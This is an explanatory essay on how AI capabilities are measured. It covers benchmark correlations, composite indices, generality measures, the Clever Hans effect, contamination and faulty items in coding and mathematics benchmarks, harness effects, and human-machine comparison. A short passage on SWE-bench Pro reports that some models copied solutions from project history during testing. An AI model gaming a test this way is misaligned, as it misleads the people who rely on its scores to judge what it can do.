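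Capability benchmarks may agree because reasoning and knowledge are different abilities that happen to improve together in current models, or because the benchmarks measure the same thing under different names. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need models that are strong in reasoning and weak in knowledge, or the reverse.

Correlations also don't measure how good the models are. Suppose three models score 90, 95 and 99 on a test of general knowledge, and 10, 15 and 19 on a test of spatial reasoning. The correlation is perfect, but all three models are bad at spatial reasoning.

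#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit the reported results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score on it is 50 percent. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

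The index helps to compare models that never took the same test, which is useful because old models have no scores on new benchmarks and new models get nearly full marks on old ones. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, B's results connect A with C. But the formula gives each model a single capability score, so two models at 150 could have quite different strengths. The high correlations make the index a reasonable summary of progress, but they do not show that it measures a single thing inside the models.

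### One number or many

The writer Scott Alexander defends the idea of general intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), arguing that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. When people say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and many other things. The concept of strength is useful because these abilities usually go together, and it doesn't require a hidden essence. Alexander compares the 0.72 correlation between mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, with the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands.

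He accepts that the concept has limits. Nobody can say objectively whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but lose a fight. If the different kinds of strength turned out to be unrelated, he thinks people could reasonably stop using the word. He argues that AI's different abilities have stayed related, since making models larger and training them on more data has improved them at a very wide range of tasks.

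In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject any attempt to rank all minds on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the countless possible goals and environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make.

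Suppose a model and a person have these scores:

| | Mathematics | Understanding everyday scenes | Average | Average if mathematics counts double | Average if scenes count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95 | 35 | 65 | 75 | 55 |
| Person | 60 | 70 | 65 | 63 | 67 |

Who ranks as more intelligent overall depends on how much weight each task gets. IQ tests do not settle how to weight the tasks, since they give little weight to abilities that nearly everyone has. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to program it, but this ability hardly features in ordinary ideas of general intelligence.

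Alexander and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. We can compare Einstein with a toddler without weighting the items on Alexander's list, because Einstein is better at all of them. A new model is often better than the one it replaces at nearly everything on the list, so it makes sense to call it more intelligent. Such a clear advantage is rare between a model and a person, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel have the stronger case about that comparison. The correlations among models do not help with it, for the same reason that the pupils' scores did not help with the calculator.

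Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a high IQ score nor a bizarre mistake shows whether an AI system has broad abilities. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as evidence against their general intelligence.

#### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop measuring intelligence and measure generality, meaning how well a system does on average over a range of tasks:

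generality of M = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q determines how often each task comes up. Dhar and colleagues contrast this with two assumptions they consider unnecessary: that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains success. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. A robot prepared only for handball and badminton may fail at polo. An engineer who trains and tests a robot on all three can make a good all-rounder without a theory of "athletic intelligence".

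The proposal suits anyone who only wants to know whether a system will be useful. Somebody still has to choose Q, so the problem of weights remains. If most of the tasks in Q involve programming, a model that can program but do little else will appear general. The proposal at least makes the choice visible, so others can object to it.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models may both succeed on half of all tasks, though one fails only the hardest and the other fails many trivial ones. They therefore also plot success against difficulty, and define a second measure of generality as 1/S, where S is how widely a model's successes are spread over the range of difficulty. Used alone, this measure can rate a less capable model as more general. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The first model's successes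 are less spread out, so by the formula it is about eleven times as general, although the second solves all the same tasks and more. The measure is useful only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the model can solve.

### Whether benchmark success carries over

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmarks cannot show generalisable competence, meaning ability that carries over to tasks outside the benchmark. Some of his objections concern faulty questions and leaked answers, but others would apply even to a benchmark without these faults.

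One objection to inferring a general capacity from a score on a task is that developers choose designs and training methods for the scores they produce. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Psychologists have a similar problem with IQ tests, since coaching raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting anything else. Another objection is that a task may require general ability in people but not in machines, as turned out to be the case with chess.

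Fodor takes results on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, as a sign that language models answer differently from people, perhaps by superficial shortcuts. Experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and about four times as well on the harder ones, while language models scored about the same on both. The difference is real, but it need not come from such shortcuts. A model trained on thousands of textbooks may recall an obscure fact as easily as a well-known one.

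Much of Fodor's evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced, and newer results are mixed:

- He cites studies in which rewording a question changed a model's answer. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 was consistent on nearly all of Jiang and Zhai's reworded puzzles except the longest.
- He doubts that success on RE-Bench, a set of seven short machine-learning assignments, shows that a model can do research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents support him, since they managed all the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected.

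A benchmark that required proofs in Lean could meet another of his objections. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, only the final number counts, so a model could get it right without sound reasoning. With Lean proofs, a computer would check every step.

Fodor concludes that benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of general ability. They do carry some information about other tasks, since Kearns could use them to predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks. But most benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions that a computer can mark, so predicting one from another is easier than predicting how a model will do at work. Naam estimates that models inside AI companies reach 80 percent success on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes, which suggests that the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work is large. Dhar and colleagues found that models' scores on ARC puzzles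 did not match their standing on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because people may vote for an answer's style.

### Inferring abilities from what each task demands

Factor analysis needs a population of similar systems, so it doesn't work for a single system of a new kind. An alternative is to start with the tasks and work out what each one requires.

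John Burden and colleagues did this in 2023 for simulated agents that search for food in a virtual arena. They built statistical models, called measurement layouts, of how the features of a task combine with an agent's abilities to produce success or failure. For example, if an agent reaches large, distant pieces of food but misses small ones nearby, it probably moves around well but sees poorly. They used such patterns to infer separate profiles for 68 agents that had entered a competition.

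Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating what a question demands, covering abilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, and several kinds of knowledge. The language model GPT-4o then rates each question. Each rating runs from 0 to 5, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to choose small but informative sets of test questions.

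Consider two questions, with ratings made up for illustration:

| | "Eight of every nine bricks in a wall are red. How many of 36 bricks are red?" | "How many grams of oxygen are there in 36 grams of water?" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 0 | 3 |

Both answers are 32, and both come from multiplying 36 by 8/9. But to answer the second question, a solver has to know or work out that oxygen makes up eight-ninths of the mass of water.

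The tester plots a model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale, and takes the level at which it succeeds half the time as its ability. Suppose a model's ability is 3.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4 in verbal comprehension and 1.5 in natural science. It should get the question about bricks right and will probably get the one about water wrong. If it does get the water question wrong, the profile suggests that it lacked the scientific knowledge, and the tester can check this by adding the missing fact to the prompt. A single score for mathematics would have given the tester no reason to expect different results on the two questions.

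The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. If the questions in a mathematics benchmark require a lot of scientific knowledge, a low score may be due mostly to gaps in that knowledge. If they all require about the same level of quantitative reasoning, the benchmark cannot distinguish a good mathematician from an excellent one.

A profile does not depend on who else took the test, unlike g or an IQ score. A question's demands stay the same when better models appear, whereas an IQ of 100 means only that someone did as well as the average person.

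Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a program to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's demands and how hard the answer was to guess. It predicted better than programs that worked from the text of the question, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put its accuracy at about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed, because if a model gets 80 percent of questions right, always predicting success will be 80 percent accurate.

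The method still depends on a list of abilities that people chose, and on GPT-4o's judgement of how much of each a question needs. If AI is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think, the list may be missing some of the demands that questions make on a model. For example, counting the letters in a word is very easy for an adult but can be difficult for a model that reads text in fragments of several letters. If such a demand is missing from the list, a model with a strong profile would fail questions it should find easy. A tester who saw several of these failures could look for what they have in common and add a scale for it.

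## How a high score can arise without the ability

A profile of abilities, like a single score, is valid only if the system succeeded by using those abilities. If it reached the right answers another way, it gets credit for something it can't do. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

### Clever Hans

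In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. If someone asked for seven plus five, Hans tapped his hoof twelve times. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals. In 1904, a committee of experts found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by controlling who knew the answer. In one experiment, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when nobody did. He also did badly when he could not see the questioner.

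Pfungst noticed that, without realizing it, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, then raised their heads very slightly when it reached the right number. He could make Hans start and stop tapping by copying these movements on purpose, without asking him anything.

The horse Hans succeeded many times on many different sums without doing arithmetic. He had a remarkable ability to read his questioners' movements, which the committee that investigated him had missed. New sums could not reveal this, because whoever asked them knew the answers and gave the same signal. Researchers now avoid the problem with blind testing, in which nobody the animal can see or hear knows the answer.

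*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple programs could predict the right answers on several language-model benchmarks from superficial features of the questions. Language models could therefore have used the same shortcut, though this does not prove that any did.

### Logic questions answered without logic

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DivLogicEval*, looked for a shortcut by asking a model not to use the ability in question. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 two popular multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning, ReClor and LogiQA2. Then they gave it the same tests with an added instruction to answer as well as it could without any logical reasoning. They did the same with a new test of their own:

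| | Usual instructions | Told not to use logic |
|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| LogiQA2 | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| DivLogicEval | 32.2% | 28.6% |

GPT-3.5 did slightly better on both of the popular tests when told to avoid logic. The tests had 1,000 and 1,470 questions, so differences this small could be luck. Chung and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the options in four different orders. The model's strict score on LogiQA2 rose from 15.9 to 20.7 percent, which is harder to explain as luck. In any case, the scores should have fallen if the model had been relying on logic and then stopped.

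The model may have ignored the instruction, and Chung and colleagues accept that it probably did not stop using logical reasoning completely. But the result fits their suspicion that general knowledge is enough to answer many of the questions. If a passage describes a hospital that hired more nurses, a reader may be able to pick the sensible conclusion without following the argument.

To make general knowledge useless, the researchers had a program generate a logical formula and check which conclusions follow from it, then replaced the letters in the formula with unrelated everyday sentences. A question might begin, "If the dog is asleep, a woman is playing the guitar." Knowing about dogs or guitars doesn't help answer it. GPT-3.5 did worse on this test when told to avoid logic, as a model that can use logic should. But its original score was only seven points above the 25 percent expected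 from guessing, so it had little logical ability to suppress.

Repeating each question with the options in a different order also helps to detect guessing. Someone who guesses at random gets 25 percent of ordinary four-option questions right, but gets only (1/4)^4, or about 0.4 percent, right in all four orders. In one trial on DivLogicEval, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same ordinary score, at 32.4 and 32.2 percent. When they had to answer correctly in all four orders, Gemini scored 8.0 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 12.3 percent.

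### Answers the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its new code passes a set of hidden tests. Since the original fixes are public, a model may have read them during training, which researchers call contamination.

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI staff became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems they considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these problems required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting might have appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2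 of the software.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for details of each problem over 15 rounds. All three models reproduced some original fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini did so for one problem when it had only the problem's identification number.

Being able to recite a fix doesn't show how many points the model gained from it. Chung and colleagues measured the effect more directly in an older model, Meta's Llama 2. Further training on SNLI, a public collection of sentence pairs with questions, raised the model's SNLI score from 41.1 to 53.8 percent. Its score on DivLogicEval, which combines sentences from SNLI into new puzzles, rose only from 26.9 to 28.1 percent.

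A model can also find the answers during the test. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, takes its 731 public problems from the recorded history of software projects. Artificial Analysis dropped it from an index of coding ability because some models had copied solutions from that history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Testers can delete the history and keep new problems private. A more thorough remedy is to use problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A model had no known answers to memorise, although each problem loses this protection once someone publishes a solution.

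### Questions that are themselves faulty

OpenAI also checked whether the SWE-bench Verified problems were fair. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of these problems. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

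Most of these faults lower scores. The 59.4 percent comes to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full benchmark. If those 82 could be solved only by luck or memory, a perfect programmer relying on neither would score about 84 percent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress. On problems like these, contamination and faulty tests together can rank a worse programmer above a better one, because the worse model passes if it remembers a required name that the better model does not.

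OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken problems (27.4 percent), while experienced engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In one problem described by The Decoder, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

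Leading models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the problems were broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the broken ones would score 70 percent. To score 80.3 percent, the top model would have had to pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these probably had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. The AI agents named this as the main fault in 4.1 percent of all the problems, and the engineers chose it more often than any other fault in 9.4 percent.

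Even the higher figure may be too low. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, but weak tests are easiest to find among problems that models pass. Checking only the problems a model failed tends to turn up reasons to raise its score. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code, describes a similar bias. If researchers recheck an answer key only where a system disagrees with it, every correction favours the system. The study's remedy was to recheck every answer against rules fixed in advance.

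OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. But it published examples, so others can check whether the tests require a name or an extra space that the description left out.

FrontierMath, the benchmark of advanced mathematics, had a similar flaw. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The faulty problems had therefore made the models look worse at mathematics than they were.

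### Help from the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple grid games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and their scores depend on how few actions they need compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results on the same day. These are some of them, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

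| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. These features made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with the memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

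OpenAI had found the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. This is like a chess player having a list of her recent moves and a few notes, but forgetting after each move why she made it.

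The memory features do not contain solutions to the games, so the 99.9 percent is not an illusion like Hans's arithmetic. But it is misleading to credit the score to the model alone or to compare it with a score from the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement.

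The right score to use depends on which system the claim is about. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to measure a model with the features its developer designed for it. A customer who will use those features needs the score from the second harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled, and does not claim that either shows that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

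Who supplied the method also matters. Astra could write and run code in a third harness, and it wrote its own program to solve a game with a maze. If engineers had written that program and put it in the harness, they would deserve much of the credit for escaping the maze. ARC Prize attributes the results in this harness to the model and its tools together.

Testers can separate the model's contribution to a score from the harness's by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The Center for AI Safety does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where every model runs in the same plain harness. The same harness may still suit some models better than others, as Harding and Sharadin warned about identical prompts.

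### When a test becomes a target

Suppose a company can improve its programming model in two ways. A month of work on general skill raises both the model's benchmark score and its usefulness to customers by 5 points. A week of practice on benchmark-style questions raises the score by 5 points but usefulness by only 1. If customers ignore the benchmark, the company works on general skill, and the score is a good guide to usefulness. If customers start choosing models by their scores, the company has a reason to practise for the benchmark. After four weeks of practice, the score has risen by 20 points and usefulness by only 4.

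Under Goodhart's law, once a test score becomes a target, a rise in the score is less reliable evidence of ability. This can happen even when the questions and marking stay the same and nobody cheats.

Automatic essay marking provides an extreme example. The Educational Testing Service in the United States marks essays with a program called e-rater, which measures features that usually accompany good writing, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. The critic Les Perelman used a program called BABEL to produce essays that were strong in all three but had no coherent meaning, and e-rater gave them high marks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) includes this among 24 cases in which a system did well on a benchmark but badly at what mattered in use.

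Companies can also raise a published score without changing the model, by testing it several times and reporting the best result. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the model's average. TNW reports that OpenAI altered five figures after publishing its announcement of Astra. It also reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call rerunning tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that settings and marking are often still changing just before a launch. Companies could settle the question by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing all of them.

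#### Whether test scores carry over to real work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 percent of these the second time, so METR treated a 68 percent acceptance rate as a perfect score.

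Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests. Some of these had passed even though they did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review.

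A gap like this can exist without developers optimizing for the test, because automatic tests never checked for style. If developers had been optimizing for it, the gap should have grown over time. METR did find that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but it considers this weak evidence. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant among the leading models alone. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

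In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied newer models by following developers who lost access to one. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers and measured how many of their proposed changes became part of a project within seven days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

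The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for everybody. If Fable 5 users' acceptance rate had fallen by 3 points during the suspension and other developers' by 2, only 1 point would count as the effect of losing the model. The actual estimate was that access to Fable 5 raised acceptance by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Because that interval includes zero, the result shows no clear gain in acceptance, despite Fable 5's 11-point advantage on the benchmark.

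The design is good because it follows the same people, but acceptance is a poor measure of usefulness here. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already got 92.7 percent of their changes accepted, so no model could have raised that rate by more than about 7 points. In a sample that Hua examined, 95 percent of the changes had been accepted by the same people who proposed them. Burden (2024) points out more generally in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that two systems can both score 99 percent and have different abilities if the test cannot distinguish between high performers.

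Even an accepted change may not have its intended effect. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 accepted changes meant to make software faster brought no significant improvement or made it slower. Hua's result is a good reason not to assume that a higher score means more finished work, but it is weak evidence that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8.

### What remains after someone finds a flaw

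People who discover a flaw in a test sometimes conclude that the systems that passed it lack the ability. That goes too far, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it. Models with the ability pass her test 90 percent of the time, and models without it pass 5 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability is

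0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95 percent

She then learns that the answers had leaked, so a model without the ability would have passed 60 percent of the time. The chance becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60 percent

The leak removes most of the support the score provided, but it does not bring the chance that the model has the ability below the 50 percent she started with. The chance would fall below that only if the model did badly on a new test where the leak is no help. Hans failed a test of this kind when Pfungst gave him one.

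Corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the results on the new version as a significant increase in mathematical ability. OpenAI helped pay for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which makes the 98 percent that its *GPT-6 Astra* reports on the hardest section less convincing. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was the leader when Epoch released the corrected version, and OpenAI's access cannot explain that result.

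A faulty test can also hide an ability, and replacing the test can reveal it. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another coding test in its index, GPT-5.5's index score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro but 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

New tasks can provide evidence of a model's ability even when researchers distrust the old ones. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) doubts that some well-known benchmarks measure what they are said to measure, partly because of experiments with reworded problems. But it reports evidence from new tasks resembling invented languages that models can form abstractions based on meaning.

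OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa Norway IQ test, which is free to take online, so it may have seen the puzzles or discussions of them before. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, by Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, calls the score absurd and blames the weight that IQ tests give to knowledge and speed. The score may be too high, but this test consists of visual patterns, which need little knowledge. Someone who suspects that o3 had seen the puzzles can write new ones of the same kind and see whether the score falls, which is better evidence than intuition about whether the score is plausible.

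## How an ability can go unshown

New puzzles could show whether o3's IQ score was too high. Finding out whether a score is too low is harder, because the tester has to guess what held the system back. This is the main difficulty for the demonstrated definition, under which a system gets no credit for an ability until someone finds a test that reveals it.

### Fair comparisons between different minds

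Babies drop their favourite toys, perhaps because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps just because they have poor control of their hands. To find out which, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers should take the same care with machines. He wants comparisons to be "species-fair", so that neither side fails because of a constraint that has little to do with the ability. He recommends three methods, with examples from programs that label images:

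- Give the machine human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a program labels it a dog. When one team made the alterations work on programs that viewed images through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
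- Give each side its own version of the task. When researchers shrink the visible part of a photograph, people's accuracy drops suddenly at a certain size. The programs' accuracy declined gradually on pieces chosen for people, but it also dropped suddenly on pieces chosen for programs.

A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak English, but this may only be because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

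Unequal preparation can also make a comparison unfair. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at choosing the verb in sentences such as "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are hungry". Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that when he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. Both the people and the models may have learned something from their preparation.

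### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging language models by human standards without a good reason. They think researchers who study these models readily suspect that a success is misleading but seldom suspect that a failure is. They describe two types of this bias.

The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that failure always shows a lack of ability. It overlooks three kinds of obstacle:

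- The test may demand an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured which sentence the models considered more probable. The second method often gave better results, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks".
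- Another process may interfere. Small models trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, can develop a general method while still relying partly on memorised sums. Their answers to new sums improve once the memorised ones fade.

The second type, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a model's success because the model used a method that people would not. Millière and Rathkopf would not count looking up memorised sums as addition, but they would accept any general method of adding, however strange. A critic caught in the mimicry trap may be making this mistake. The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related mistake, "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human ability.

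Someone could use these warnings to excuse any failure. For example, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that some models failed because they did not reliably find the right line of reasoning, rather than because they lacked the ability. But finding the right line of reasoning is arguably a large part of the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure only if an obstacle lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. The first condition is easy to check by removing the obstacle, but the second can remain in dispute. In the analogies with a scrambled alphabet, for example, keeping track of positions may be an extra demand or part of solving the analogy.

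### Right answers in the probabilities

A false-belief test checks whether someone understands that other people can be mistaken. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study without him seeing. Ed should still look for them in the hall. In the matching true-belief story, Ed watches her move them, so he should look in the study.

A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. If a tester asks it to reply with "A" or "B", it may just write another question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model may still show the ability being tested in the probabilities it gives to different completions. It cites the false-belief experiments in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

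Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on 192 versions of 12 such stories. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the researchers checked whether "hall" or "study" was more probable. They scored every model this way, so the experiment does not show that any of them would have failed to give a written answer. It does show how much a tester can learn from a base model without asking for one. These are the results for the largest base version of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public:

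| Unfinished sentence | Ed did not see the move | Ed saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "Ed goes to get the keys from the" | 83% correct | 75% correct |
| "Ed thinks the keys are in the" | 98% correct | 35% correct |

People answer about 83 percent of the false-belief questions correctly, and the model's score in the first column is at least as high. But in one of the true-belief conditions, the model scored below chance. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" pushes the model toward the place where the keys are not, because people often use the word when a belief may be wrong. In a smaller version of OLMo 2, they isolated the pattern of internal activity that goes with "thinks". When they subtracted it, the model did better on true beliefs and worse on false ones.

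The weakness may not be general. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which also used probabilities, found models more accurate overall when the character knew where the item was. Either way, reading probabilities removes one obstacle to showing an ability but doesn't rule out shortcuts. Only the true-belief stories revealed that the model was relying partly on a word.

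#### Whether this counts as observing performance

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, treat written answers as evidence of performance, internal activity as evidence of competence, and probabilities as something in between. However, the core of a language model produces only probabilities, so they are also evidence of performance, and more direct evidence than the finished text.

This is still performance, but on an easier task, because the tester has supplied the two options. Suppose a model gives "hall" a probability of 2 percent, "study" 1 percent and "car" 60 percent. The tester marks the model correct because "hall" is more probable than "study", but the model would usually produce "car" if it had to write its own answer. The result is also weak evidence of how well a chat product works, because its users never see the probabilities.

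To read a model's internal activity, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the activity. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may compute the fact itself, and that the model may never use the information the probe finds. They describe how researchers addressed both problems in a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Very simple probes could recover the positions of the pieces. When the researchers edited the model's internal record of these positions, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

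The edited model's moves are observed behaviour, so they can count under the demonstrated definition. A probe's reading alone is evidence about the model, but it is not behaviour.

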